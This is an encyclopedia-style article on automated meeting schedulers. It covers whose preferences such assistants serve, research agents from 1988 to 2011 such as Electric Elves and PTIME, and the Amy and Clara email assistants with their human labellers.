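# Automated meeting schedulers as delegates for several people, from Amy and Clara to language-model calendar agents

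## What arranging a meeting asks of an assistant

An automated meeting scheduler is software that finds a time for a meeting on somebody's behalf. It reads a calendar, works out which times are possible, writes to the other people or their assistants, and books the time they agree on, as a secretary would by hand. The job is odd to delegate because one person typically gives the instructions, but the meeting can't be booked until somebody else agrees. Bruner (2017), in *Jason Laska and Michael Akilian on using AI to schedule meetings*, quotes Akilian, a co-founder of the scheduling company Clara Labs, as calling it "fundamentally a negotiation".

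Attempts to automate the job fall into four periods. Researchers built experimental schedulers between 1988 and 2011. From 2014 to 2018, companies offered email assistants, which wrote to the other participants once a person copied them into an email thread. These services declined between 2018 and 2023. Since 2023, the work has been taken over by calendar agents, which are language models that read calendars and messages and can send mail or create and move events.

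Amy was an email assistant from a company called x.ai. *Is Now a Good Time to Meet Your New Virtual Assistant* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) describes it as a software agent that corresponds with the user and the user's contacts. According to the company's *About Us* page, x.ai dates from 2014 and had Dennis Mortensen as its chief executive. The company is different from xAI, the artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk announced in July 2023 (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*).

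### Organizer, invitees and principals

Suppose Ana wants to meet Ben and Chloe. Ana is the organizer, the person who asks for the meeting. With the email assistants, the organizer was also the subscriber. Ben and Chloe are invitees, and neither of them hired Ana's assistant. Ben may have a secretary who answers his mail, and Chloe may use a scheduler from a rival company.

Calendar programs already use a version of these roles in the messages they exchange. Daboo (2009), in *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)*, defines an internet standard for these messages. The organizer can issue, change or cancel an invitation. An attendee can accept, decline, ask for the latest version, or send a counter-proposal, which the organizer can refuse. The organizer keeps "complete control" over the master copy of the event. A helper appears only as a tag on a message, showing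 that the sender acted for the organizer or an attendee. Douglass (2024), in *Calendar and scheduling*, revises the standard but keeps the roles, and says, without giving figures, that counter-proposals are "little used".

The standard specifies who may send which message, but not whom an assistant works for. An assistant's *principal* is a person on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it follows. Under Anthropic's guidance for its Claude language models, a model should take its principals' instructions into account. It should also respect the interests of other people in a conversation, but they have no authority to direct it. In a negotiation, for example, the model should be honest and considerate toward the other side "without representing their interests".

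That is one company's rule for its own models, but the distinction fits Ana's case well. If Ben writes that he is away on Tuesday morning, Ana's assistant has to take this into account, since a meeting he cannot attend is no use to her. If he writes "make it Wednesday, please", the assistant learns that he wants Wednesday, but it is not obliged to choose that day.

In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of language-model assistants that serve one user and come to involve other people. They too reserve "principal" for a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources the assistant should represent or act upon. Their much broader term "multi-user" covers any setting in which several people use or address the same assistant. Ben is in such a setting once he answers the assistant's email, but he is still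 not its principal.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most current research systems may involve several people, but all except one of them mainly supply information. They study an alternative, an assistant with several independent principals who each have their own objectives. Ana, Ben and Chloe would be *co-equal principals* if they shared one assistant and none of them had authority over the others, as three partners in a firm might. If a manager shares an assistant with two subordinates, it also has three principals, but her rank can settle a disagreement. If each person has a separate assistant, each assistant has only one principal, and any conflict between them is handled in messages between the assistants.

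### What rules a time out, and what only ranks it

A *hard constraint* rules a time out, such as a flight or an immovable appointment. A *preference* ranks or scores the possible times. *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention* (2021) gives the textbook form of the problem. A schedule is valid if no participant has overlapping meetings or a meeting at a time when they are unavailable. The best valid schedule has the largest sum of the participants' preference scores across all meetings. The validity conditions are hardly open to dispute, but adding people's scores together and counting everyone's equally is a choice.

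In practice, the line between constraints and preferences is not fixed. *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype scheduler called MeetMate, which turns every wish into a test that a time either passes or fails. The tests are listed in order of priority, and even attendance is on the list. In one sample, working hours come first, followed by the presence of two colleagues, Jennifer and then Enock, so if no time suits both, the meeting goes ahead without Enock. Enock may regard his other appointment as a hard constraint, but the scheduler treats his presence as one of the organizer's preferences, and a language model infers its rank from the organizer's wording.

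An assistant can apply only the constraints and preferences it has access to, and usually that means one calendar. In *Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling*, Garrido and Sycara (1996) gave each agent its own user's calendar and preferences. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft email assistant that read only the subscriber's calendar and a few default preferences, such as the usual meeting length, and learned the rest by asking the invitees. Within a single organization, an assistant may be able to read everyone's free and busy times. MeetMate could do this but, for privacy, could not see meeting titles or guest lists, so a time marked busy could be a court hearing or an hour someone would merely prefer to keep clear.

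Lawless and colleagues also measured how much a calendar leaves out. For a week, 64 employees of a large technology company kept a diary of the 114 meetings they arranged. For each meeting, they phrased a request to an imaginary chat assistant, then looked at the times a commercial calendar tool suggested and wrote down what they would want changed. The opening requests omitted the meeting's length 57 percent of the time, the time frame 28 percent of the time, and the attendees 4 percent of the time. Participants often objected to the suggested times because of things that were in no calendar. One had planned a day off without entering it, another knew that a colleague's displayed working hours were wrong, and a third wanted to know whether the entries in other people's calendars were "actual meetings or self-imposed work blocks".

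These were all organizers at one company, and they were partly guessing at what attendees wanted, so the study probably understates how much information is missing about invitees. Information about the organizer's own preferences is also incomplete. Lawless and colleagues draw on psychological research which holds that people often form their preferences while choosing, and participants who later tried MeetMate discovered what they wanted by turning down suggestions. So an assistant has to ask its own principal as well as the invitees. Each question takes up someone's time, and offers also reveal information. If Ben is offered Monday morning, he can infer that Ana has nothing booked then.

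### Three people and six slots

In an example without those difficulties, Ana, Ben and Chloe have honestly scored each of six half-days from 0 to 10, and an assistant can see all their scores.

| | Mon am | Mon pm | Tue am | Tue pm | Wed am | Wed pm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (organizer) | 9 | busy | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | busy | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Chloe | 2 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 | busy |
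| Total, where all are free | 13 | – | – | 18 | 20 | – |
| Lowest score, where all are free | 2 | – | – | 5 | 3 | – |

Hard constraints rule out Monday afternoon for Ana, Tuesday morning for Ben and Wednesday afternoon for Chloe, which leaves Monday morning, Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning. Three reasonable rules for choosing among the remaining slots would each pick a different one.

If the assistant takes Ana's favourite slot, it books Monday morning. Ana called the meeting, the assistant is hers, and the others marked the slot as possible. But Ben and Chloe get a 2 each, and the total of 13 is the lowest of the three. If the assistant takes the highest total, it books Wednesday morning, with 20 points. That suits the invitees very well but leaves Ana with a 3 for her own meeting. If it picks the slot with the highest minimum score, it books Tuesday afternoon, where nobody scores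 below 5 and the total is two points lower than Wednesday's.

Two of these rules have names in research on group recommenders, programs that suggest one item to several people. *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) lists the highest total as "Additive Utilitarian" and the best result for the worst-off as "Least Misery". It also lists several other rules, including approval voting, which counts how many people score an option above some threshold. Someone has to set that threshold, and here the choice determines which day wins. If it is "above 4", Tuesday afternoon wins with three approvals to Wednesday morning's two. If it is "above 7", Wednesday morning wins with two approvals and Tuesday afternoon gets none.

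An assistant can also favor the organizer to different degrees. Yang and colleagues write the general problem as a weighted sum, in which each principal's score is multiplied by a weight that someone sets outside the calculation. If Ben and Chloe each have a weight of 1 and Ana has a weight of *w*, the totals are 9*w* + 4 for Monday morning, 5*w* + 13 for Tuesday afternoon and 3*w* + 17 for Wednesday morning. Wednesday has the highest total when *w* is below 2, Tuesday when it is between 2 and 2.25, and Monday when it is above 2.25. An assistant that gives Ana, its subscriber, a weight of 2.5 will therefore book Monday, the time she would have picked alone, even though it adds up everyone's scores.

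Another weakness of the sum is that it treats Ana's 9 and Ben's 9 as the same amount of satisfaction, which nobody can check. If Ben and Chloe had given every slot half as many points, the effect on the result would have been the same as counting Ana's scores double. Choosing the slot that is best for the worst-off person has the same problem, because that rule also compares one person's low score with another's.

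People can also change the outcome by turning a preference into a hard constraint. If Ana, who dislikes Wednesday morning, blocks it out for desk work, Tuesday afternoon has the highest total of the remaining slots. Her score for the chosen slot rises from 3 to 5, though she hasn't changed any scores. If she also blocks Tuesday afternoon, only Monday morning is left, and every rule selects it, her favourite. Ben and Chloe can block Monday morning in the same way. None of this need be dishonest, as the diarist's question about self-imposed work blocks suggests, and an assistant that reads only free and busy marks cannot tell that a block reflects a preference.

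Finding a common free slot therefore does not settle whose preferences count, though many people would still call it success. In a meeting test that Yang and colleagues gave to language models, a run succeeds if the final time meets every required person's stated constraints and the model has not made up anyone's availability. Monday morning, Tuesday afternoon and Wednesday morning would all pass.

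The difficulty can arise with only two people. Cranshaw and colleagues report that 84 percent of requests in the main Calendar.help trial were for two-person meetings, though the many recruiters among the users may have raised that share. Without Chloe in the example, Ana's favourite is still Monday morning, which scores 9 for her and 2 for Ben, while Tuesday afternoon has both a higher total and a higher lowest score.

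Real assistants rarely have the whole table, and many never apply an explicit rule. If an assistant offers times one by one and stops at the first that everyone accepts, the order of its offers acts as a rule. The rule can be even harder to identify when the assistant is a language model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) cites work by Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile in which models made recommendations to groups without being told how to combine the members' wishes. The results could resemble those of an established rule even when the model's explanation did not match its recommendation. A scheduler would show the same mismatch if it booked Wednesday morning and said it had done so to protect the worst-off person, because Ana, with her 3, would be worse off then than anyone would be on Tuesday afternoon.

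## Research schedulers, 1988 to 2011

The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe assumes that all three record their commitments where an assistant can read them, but most office workers in the 1980s did not. *Why CSCW Applications Fail* (Grudin, 1988) opened with automatic meeting scheduling as an example of how software for groups, or computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), kept attracting investment but falling short of expectations.

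Many electronic calendars of the time included a scheduling feature. The organizer entered a list of names, and the program checked their calendars, found a time when everyone was free and notified them. Grudin used Ehrlich's field data to argue that the feature would rarely work. Managers had electronic calendars mainly because their secretaries maintained them. Few of their subordinates kept one, so when a manager called a staff meeting, the program found every hour open and booked over people's real commitments. Managers who wanted to meet each other did have calendars to compare, but Ehrlich wrote that for them "free time is never really free". A manager might reject the whole system if somebody filled an open hour without permission, so it was wiser to ask the secretary anyway.

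Grudin's explanation was that the benefits and the work fell to different people. The person who called the meeting, usually a manager, saved time, while subordinates had to maintain calendars they would not otherwise have used. He asked whether a program is worth having if it takes an hour a week from every member of a group to save one person an hour, and whether the answer changes if that person is the group's manager. He thought companies built such features anyway because managers decided what to build and could easily imagine the benefit to people like themselves. Email was his counterexample, because everyone who uses it both sends and receives, and so shares the benefits and burdens about equally.

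This argument depended partly on how few people kept electronic calendars, and that changed. Mosier and Tammaro (1997), in *When Are Group Scheduling Tools Useful?*, studied people who used a commercial program called Meeting Maker. Participants found it easy to schedule meetings with the program, and 90 percent wanted to keep it after the study. The remaining problems came from colleagues who did not use it or had no access to it.

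### One agent per person

Artificial intelligence researchers instead gave each person a software agent that keeps the calendar private and answers questions about it. In *Adaptive surrogate agents*, Sen and Durfee (1994) worked out how such agents could agree on a time. The organizer's agent, called the host, announces the meeting and proposes one or more times. Each invitee's agent checks its user's calendar and sends back a bid, which is information about the user's availability. If the bids reveal a time that suits everyone, the host books it. Otherwise, the host keeps proposing new times until the agents find one that works or run out of possibilities.

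The host's agent can propose only its best time or, say, its best three, and an invitee's agent can answer yes or no or suggest other times. Both must also decide whether to hold a time while the others are still considering it. Suppose Ben's agent has told Ana's that Tuesday at ten is possible, and another invitation for that hour arrives before Chloe's agent has replied. If Ben's agent has tentatively held the hour, it must decline the new invitation, perhaps for a meeting that Chloe can't attend, but if it hasn't, it may commit Ben to two meetings at once.

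Sen and Durfee calculated how these choices affect the number of rounds of messages. In their examples, a host wants a two-hour meeting with two invitees, and each calendar has ten blocks of five hours, so the meeting can start at four times within a block. Suppose that in every block the host is free for one of these start times, one invitee for two and the other for three. The chance that the host's start time suits both invitees is then 2/4 × 3/4, or 3/8. If the host proposes one time per round, it needs about 2.6 rounds on average when it succeeds, and it fails in all ten blocks less than 1 percent of the time.

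Now suppose the host has three free positions per block, and the invitees have one and two. The chance that a given proposal suits both invitees falls to 1/4 × 2/4, or 1/8, and the average rises to 6.7 rounds. A host with more free time therefore takes longer, because it has more free times that the busier invitees can't make.

The host can avoid some of this waste by first asking how many free positions each invitee has in each block, then starting with the most promising block. The question adds a round, but it is worthwhile when the calendars are unevenly filled, as in a third example where the host would otherwise start early in the period, when one invitee is busy.

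| Average rounds needed | One time per round | Three times per round | Ask about free time first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host busier than the invitees | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Host freer than the invitees | 6.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Unevenly filled calendars | 10.7 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

No strategy was best in every case, so Sen and Durfee proposed that agents choose one for each meeting. An agent should generally hold a time if everyone is likely to accept it. It should make an exception when many meetings are competing for the same part of the calendar and there are plenty of other times for this one. Speed also has a price in privacy, since asking about free time first means that invitees reveal how busy they are in every block. (Experiments in the 2020s put numbers on such losses.)

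These calculations measure the number of messages, not how much anyone likes the result. Sen and Durfee left users' preferences for later work. In *A Formal Study of Distributed Meeting Scheduling* (1998), they described the task as a balance between the individual's privacy and preferences and the organization's efficient use of time. They also studied urgent meetings that fit only if agents cancel and rearrange others, which requires somebody to decide which meeting matters more.

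A company might prefer to open everyone's calendar if keeping calendars private takes so many messages. Crawford and Veloso took this idea from Microsoft Outlook and tested it with 20 simulated agents in *Opportunities for Learning in Multi-Agent Meeting Scheduling* (2004). Each agent immediately disclosed every free slot in a 50-slot week. The organizer's agent found the slots they had in common, marked its favourite as pending and asked the others to mark the same slot. An agent could mark a slot as pending for only one meeting at a time, which prevented double-booking. Once all the agents had agreed, the organizer's agent confirmed the meeting and they all added it to their calendars.

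The agents then had to schedule 20 new meetings, one of which included everybody. The number of messages barely changed when the calendars already held between 10 and 100 meetings. It rose sharply at about 120, because the agents could fit in the larger meetings only by moving existing ones, and they offered to give up occupied slots one at a time. Most of the messages concerned the one meeting for all 20 participants. Open calendars made simple cases easier to schedule, but did not help the agents decide whose existing commitment should move.

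Crawford and Veloso also noticed that only the organizer's agent expressed a preference in this system, because it chose from the common slots. Invitees can name their favourites first only if they reveal their times gradually rather than all at once. If Ana, Ben and Chloe used this system, Ana's agent would pick Monday, and the choice of protocol would settle the conflict in her favour without anyone comparing their scores.

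### Paying for influence

All these agents follow the protocol faithfully. But an agent could try to secure its user's favourite time by rejecting all others, or by exaggerating if asked for scores. In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) looked for a way of choosing that would give agents no reason to lie. They used a method the economist Edward Clarke published in 1971. Everyone states how much each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Anyone whose statement changed the winner pays a charge equal to the value everyone else lost because of the change.

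Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, applied the method to calendars in 1994. Their agents bid for meeting times with "convenience points" and paid the charge in points. The effect is easiest to see with the scores from the earlier example, if the scale has no upper limit and a point of convenience is worth exactly as much as a point of charge:

| | Mon am | Tue pm | Wed am |
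|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben and Chloe together | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 20 |

If everyone is honest, Wednesday morning wins and nobody owes anything, because it would still win or tie for first place if any one person's scores were left out. If Ana falsely claims that Monday is worth 20 points to her, Monday's total rises to 24 and it wins. Ben and Chloe get 4 points between them instead of the 17 they would have had on Wednesday, so Ana owes the difference of 13. She actually prefers Monday to Wednesday by only 6 points, so the lie leaves her 7 points worse off. A smaller lie also leaves her worse off. If she claims that Tuesday is worth 8, Tuesday wins by one point, and she gains 2 points but owes 4. If Monday really were worth 20 to her, she would gain 17 points and owe 13, leaving her 4 points better off.

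The method gives the organizer's wishes no more weight than anyone else's. Ana can still get her way, but only when she gains more from it than the others lose. Of the research schedulers described here, this one comes closest to treating the participants as equal principals, and to do so it requires a great deal of them.

The scheduler designed by Ephrati and colleagues requires participants to assign points to every possible time. The risk of losing points deters a participant from lying only if she will want them for later meetings. Someone who is leaving the company next week may as well use all her points before she goes. Ephrati and colleagues claimed that their scheduler was proof against manipulation only in a closed system, and this kind of case shows why the restriction matters. Crawford and Veloso concluded that the scheme did not guarantee honesty even under its own assumptions.

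People can also avoid the charge by lying about their availability. Ana can still block out Wednesday morning to get Tuesday afternoon. Ben and Chloe also prefer Tuesday to Monday, so once Wednesday is gone, her scores appear to change nothing and the scheme charges her nothing. A scheme that charges for preferences therefore also needs to check hard constraints, which is awkward to do without looking into people's calendars.

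The designers did try to protect privacy. *Meet your destiny* (1994), another paper by Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, describes three versions of the scheduler. The simplest to compute is a central system that works on whole calendars and does not keep them private. A distributed version handles each meeting separately and protects privacy, but it needs more computation. Petcu, Faltings and Parkes (2008) later pointed out that meeting scheduling is difficult for any central authority because the problem has no natural boundary. Ben's other meetings involve people who have meetings of their own, so a system looking for the best overall schedule has to keep including more people.

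### Agents that acted for real staff

While these researchers studied negotiation, others studied how an assistant could learn its own user's preferences. At Carnegie Mellon University, Tom Mitchell and colleagues built a calendar program that learned rules from its user's past decisions about the length, place and time of meetings, and suggested these as defaults. At MIT, Pattie Maes described agents that tracked how a user handled requests and calculated a confidence level for each prediction of the user's next decision. The user set two confidence thresholds. The agent made a suggestion above the lower one and acted by itself above the higher one. Mitchell and Maes both published accounts of this work in 1994. Their assistants learned about one person and did little to account for how that person's choices affected anyone else.

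Electric Elves combined learning and coordination in a working office. The project ran at the University of Southern California with funding from DARPA, the US military research agency. Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues presented it in *Electric Elves* as a team of agents that would take over the everyday tasks of keeping an organization coordinated. It went into continuous use at the researchers' own institute in June 2000. Each participating staff member had an agent that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, and track the user's location. If someone was still at his desk or across town when a meeting was due to start, his agent could tell the others he would be late, postpone the meeting or cancel it.

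The hard part was deciding when an agent should do these things without asking. In the first version, agents learned from their users' earlier decisions, including decisions about when to trust the agent to act alone. An unsure agent asked its user, but went ahead if the user did not answer within a time limit.

The researchers soon found several mistakes. One agent cancelled its user's meeting with the director of his division because it had generalized too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user did not answer in time. A third volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A fourth postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

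In the last mistake, unlike the others, the agent correctly applied a rule it had learned from its user, for whom a five-minute delay was a sensible response to running late. The rule did not account for the people waiting, who had to deal with one postponement after another. An agent that learns only from its own principal's decisions has no reason to consider such inconvenience, however accurately it learns.

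The researchers replaced the learned rules with a calculation that weighed the risk of a wrong decision against the harm from delay, including harm to the rest of the group. They used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for planning a sequence of actions whose results are uncertain. The agent could now hand the decision to its user, wait, and take it back if no answer came. If Ben had not said whether he was coming, his agent might also postpone the meeting by 15 minutes and ask him again before considering a cancellation, which would be harder to undo.

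This approach, known as adjustable autonomy, involves more than asking permission for everything, because a user who is stuck in traffic may be unable to answer, and a group that waits for his answer loses time just as it would if the meeting were moved. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008), a retrospective on what had gone wrong, lists adjustable autonomy among the project's main lessons, along with privacy and the social norms of an office. The agents needed detailed information about people's calendars and whereabouts, and colleagues could learn things from an agent's messages that its user might not have told them.

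The users were also mostly the researchers who had built the system or their colleagues, so they had reason to tolerate its mistakes and knew whom to complain to. A visitor whose meeting had moved 50 times would not have had that reason or known whom to contact.

### PTIME and the user's authority

PTIME, short for Personalized Time Management, left more of the choice to the user. Pauline Berry and colleagues at the research institute SRI International developed it within CALO, a DARPA-funded project of the 2000s to build an office assistant that learned from experience. The user described the meeting she wanted, and PTIME proposed several schedules. If no schedule met all her conditions, it could offer some that relaxed a condition or moved an existing meeting. She chose one, and the program used her choice to refine its model of her preferences.

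Learning in this way suits a user who cannot state her preferences in advance, and it lets a person decide on the program's proposal before the calendar changes. It also means the program learns mostly from the organizer's choices. If Ana repeatedly picks mornings, PTIME can learn that she likes them, but her choices are poor evidence of whether Ben does.

In their 2006 report on deploying PTIME, Berry and her colleagues wrote that solving the technical problems of scheduling and learning was not enough to make people adopt it. The assistant also had to fit into users' existing tools and routines, respect their authority and protect their privacy. These conditions echo Grudin's 1988 argument, but they concern users' control as well as their workload. Users gain little from delegating if they have to check everything an assistant does, but if they check nothing, it can make mistakes, as when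 the researcher's agent cancelled on the director.

The version of PTIME that the team described in 2011 was also more practical to use outside the laboratory. It could handle emailed meeting requests, work with commercial calendar systems, and schedule meetings with people who did not have PTIME. The team's evaluation focused on how useful people thought it was, which is weaker evidence than a count of meetings arranged or hours saved.

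### What worked only inside the system

By 2011, researchers had good methods for finding a common meeting time, provided that agents could read the relevant calendars. They also had protocols for running many negotiations at once without double-booking, programs that learned a user's habits, and a principled way to decide when to interrupt the user. Payment schemes offered a way to decide the harder question of whose preferences should count, but they depended on points, a closed membership and honest statements about who was busy.

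Apart from PTIME's later ability to include outsiders, these achievements depended mainly on every participant running the same system. Sen and Durfee's host agent could rely on receiving a bid in reply to its announcement because the invitee's agent followed the same protocol. The convenience points worked only among people who accepted them, and an elf could postpone a meeting smoothly only because the other attendees had elves it could notify. A shared employer made much of this possible because it could install the software, open the calendars and, if necessary, decide whose meeting was more important.

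Meetings between organizations have no such employer, and the people arranging them mostly wrote to each other. Cranshaw and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of information workers used email for scheduling. They also point out that shared calendars require people either to disclose their availability or to use compatible programs. Email requires neither, which is why the assistants of the 2010s adopted it, but an assistant that uses email has to handle whatever people write. Ben might reply that Tuesday could work if his train is on time and that Chloe should probably choose, and none of the research protocols had a message for such a reply.

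## How Amy and Clara arranged meetings, 2014 to 2018

The email assistant from x.ai, in New York, went by the names Amy and Andrew Ingram. Clara Labs, in San Francisco, sold one called Clara. Invitees didn't need to create an account or install a program, so Ana could use Amy to arrange a meeting with Ben even if he had never heard of x.ai.

Dennis Mortensen had the idea for Amy while going through an old diary. In Business Insider's *This AI personal assistant took 3 years and millions to build*, published in late 2016, he said he had 1,019 meetings in 2012 and rescheduled 672 times. He arranged them all himself, as most people do. According to OpenView's *Why Every Employee Should Have a Personal Assistant*, far less than 1 percent of knowledge workers have an assistant.

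The research schedulers had depended on a shared protocol, and Mortensen did not want one. He told GeekWire in 2015 that he expected software agents to write to each other in plain English. He argued that an agent often can't know whether its correspondent is a machine or a person, so it is safest to write something a person could read if the machine got stuck. The drawback was that Amy had to understand ordinary email.

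### From the first email to an offer

Suppose Ana writes to Ben that she would be glad to meet on Monday, and copies in Amy. According to slides from March 2015 by x.ai's chief data scientist, published as Hakka Labs' *Building Amy* (2015), the software first sorted the email by intent, such as requesting a meeting or accepting a time. Each intent had its own classifier, a statistical program that learned from labelled examples to tell emails with that intent from all others. The software also tracked how far the arrangements had got, and each change triggered an action, such as writing to the guest or sending the invitation.

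Amy turned down requests that had nothing to do with scheduling. When the reporter for MIT Technology Review asked it to remind a colleague to bring his laptop to a meeting, Amy suggested that the reporter write to the colleague directly. It explained that it tried to send only scheduling messages so that guests would treat its emails as urgent.

The software then looked for people, places and times. In one example from the slides, "lets do Tuesday at around 4", it had to find both time expressions, recognize one as a weekday and the other as an hour, join them, and convert the result into a date and time. Mortensen gave Computerworld a harder example in April 2016. If somebody wrote "let's do one", Amy had to determine whether that meant one o'clock and, if so, whether it was in the afternoon and in which time zone.

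To settle such cases, the software answered a series of yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the email accepted or declined a time, whether Amy had already proposed any times, and whether this one matched. In the slides' sample thread, Amy offered a guest 11 a.m. on a Monday, with 1 p.m. or 2 p.m. as alternatives, and the guest answered "1-2 works". The "1-2" could be a date if read alone, but after Amy's offer the reply is plainly an acceptance. It could still mean the hour from one to two or that either starting time works.

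Amy also relied on standing preferences, because many details never appeared in the email. The reviewer in RedMonk's *At Long Last, Some Scheduling Help* looked for a settings page before realizing that he should email Amy his conference number and the weekdays he was available. Mortensen told Miller, in *Innovation Hub*, that this was deliberate, because people would instruct a human assistant the same way. He also said that Amy learned preferences over time, but called this "extremely hard to implement".

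A subscriber quoted in MediaPost's December 2016 column *The Magic Of AI* said that Amy interpreted "drinks" and "breakfast" as the times of day he meant and took account of where he liked to meet. When he was traveling, Amy asked the other person to suggest a place. The columnist then subscribed herself. She wanted to meet a friend at the friend's office in New York but had not said so, and Amy booked a conference call, one of the columnist's defaults. She corrected it with one email, and Amy notified her and her friend.

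Asking first can prevent such a mistake but adds another email. Clara's chief executive, Maran Nelson, said in UC Today's *Decoding Clara* (2018) that if Clara was unsure what kind of appointment a user wanted, it might ask whether this was a coffee meeting. Serious Insights' *x.ai scheduling bot heads to the enterprise* reports a similar policy at x.ai, whose English-only assistants were meant to confirm their understanding before scheduling anything.

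### Offers, reminders and changes

Once Amy had the details, it compared the request with Ana's calendar and sent Ben a *ballot email*, a message that offers invitees a short list of times when the organizer is free. Amy offered three possible times to the MediaPost columnist and three to the CNNMoney reporter, who got them an hour after her contact had copied Amy in. If Ben picked a time, Amy sent him a calendar invitation and the job was finished.

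If an invitee did not answer, Amy sent a reminder. The MediaPost columnist got one after a few days, before she had subscribed or knew what Amy was. She suggested a different day, and Amy found a time that day that suited the man the columnist was meeting. An invitee could therefore get a time other than the three in a ballot email by asking for one.

Refusals were often harder to interpret than acceptances because people are polite. Mortensen gave Business Insider the example of a person who writes that they would love to chat today, but things have taken a turn and the two of them should get a coffee in the future. A human reader recognizes this as a cancellation, although the writer never mentions cancelling. Mortensen told CNNMoney that Amy also had to avoid mistaking a thank-you note for an attempt to cancel or reschedule.

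x.ai could make the replies easier to interpret by controlling what Amy wrote. Bruner (2016), in *Dennis Mortensen on email bots*, lists the bot's attempts to guide conversations among the subjects of an interview with him. A choice of three times has this effect whatever else it does, since the likeliest answer is one of the three.

Subscribers could move or cancel a meeting with another short email to Amy. Mortensen's 672 reschedulings suggest that this was a large part of the work. Business Insider's reporter exchanged eight emails with Amy to arrange lunch with Tom Blomfield, head of the bank Monzo, and another five when Blomfield had to change the date. According to GeekWire, Amy copied new subscribers into its emails at first so they could see how it treated their contacts.

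### When the offered times did not suit

When there was a single invitee, Ben, and he rejected all of Ana's times or proposed his own, Amy went back to Ana's calendar and tried again. Mortensen told Miller that arranging a meeting could take from half an hour to several days, and CNNMoney reported that x.ai hoped Amy would keep working on a conflict until it was solved.

Amy sometimes stopped trying to schedule a meeting and returned the task to the user. The reviewer in CBS News' *Let an AI personal assistant schedule your day* describes a recipient who was offered three possible times and kept giving noncommittal answers. Amy eventually emailed the reviewer to say that it could not get the other person to settle on a time. In Ana's case, returning the task would be reasonable, since only she could decide whether to press Ben, move something else or drop the idea.

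Meetings with several invitees were harder to arrange. Amy successfully scheduled the CBS reviewer's meeting with two other people, but the reviewer reported a limit of five attendees. The order in which Amy contacted invitees matters, but neither the review nor the x.ai slides explain it.

With the scores from the earlier example, suppose Amy offers Ana's first three free half-days, which are Monday morning, Tuesday morning and Tuesday afternoon. If Amy writes to Chloe first, Chloe picks Tuesday morning, her favorite of the three. Ben is busy then, so Amy has to go back to Chloe. If Amy writes to Ben first, he picks Tuesday afternoon, and Chloe can accept it at once. If Amy writes to both together and each names one time, it gets two different answers and has to write again. Amy could save a round by asking for every time they could manage, but the replies would be longer and harder to interpret.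 In every case, Ben and Chloe might never find out that they would both have preferred Wednesday morning, because Amy did not offer it.

In March 2015, x.ai's slides listed the preferences of several people as future work, along with the relative importance of each participant and each meeting. Mortensen told Miller that he wanted Amy to have a "really good solid understanding" of a meeting's social dynamics, which would require knowing who the participants were and whether the subscriber had met them before. After a few weeks with Amy, a reviewer published in the NZ Herald was struck by how many unwritten rules, small deceptions and struggles for power go into arranging a meeting.

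Meetings with several people remained a weak point. In late 2016 Blomfield praised Amy for one-to-one calls and meetings, but told Business Insider that it was "not yet perfect" with several participants or with a human assistant. Mortensen replied that x.ai was still training it on such cases. RedMonk's reviewer often needed to include several fellow analysts in a meeting, but could not give Amy access to their calendars. Recruiting Headlines' *Clara now offers interview scheduling support backed by machine learning* describes a later Clara Labs feature that searched several calendars to schedule a sequence of job interviews, while the recruiter kept control of their structure.

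Meetings between two x.ai subscribers were the easiest to arrange. According to GeekWire, the software had access to both calendars and both sets of preferences, so it negotiated with itself. When the MediaPost columnist used Amy to arrange a call with Mortensen, who used Andrew, they had a time within seconds. x.ai's software was then acting for two principals with equal standing. GeekWire does not report how it chose when the two subscribers preferred different times, and the speed of the result does not show whether the choice was fair.

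### The people who labelled the emails

Both companies used a *human in the loop*, meaning that paid workers checked or carried out steps the software could not do reliably. x.ai wanted to do without these workers, and Mortensen told Business Insider that the company had "no plan B". Clara Labs meant to keep them, and its head of engineering, Jason Laska, told Bruner in 2017 that the most challenging parts of the work were exactly what people should be used for.

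x.ai called its workers AI trainers. In *Being first to bring a truly intelligent vertical AI assistant to market*, Mortensen recalls that the first full-time trainer started on June 16, 2014. On the same day, the company admitted its first large batch of test users and switched on the program for labelling their emails. The program had bugs, nobody had written guidelines, and the company had misjudged how long labelling would take. It needed a week of 16-hour days to catch up.

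According to slides from March 2015, people labelled every email that went through the system, marking times, people, places and intents. Mortensen later told Business Insider that a trainer might confirm that "Wednesday" was a day and "4pm" a time, and reject the software's guess that "have a good weekend" was related to the meeting. The answers let the software proceed with that email and gave it examples to learn from.

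In April 2016, Bloomberg reported on such workers in *The Humans Hiding Behind the Chatbots*. Mortensen objected that Bloomberg had misunderstood their role. He said the trainers did not secretly write Amy's emails, and compared them to the employees who rode in Uber's experimental self-driving cars, ready to override the software. By late 2016, he said, the software wrote every email itself and read the "vast majority" without supervision.

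Liying Wang, who ran x.ai's team of trainers, told Mulay for *What's in a role* that the software sent trainers a small labelling task when it had low confidence in its reading of an email. She insisted that people never decided how Amy would respond and took no part in the scheduling. But a man who worked as a trainer in 2016 and 2017 told HireArt, the staffing firm that had placed him at x.ai, that he was surprised by how much supervision the trainers had over Amy's output, and that Amy relied on them to get its responses right.

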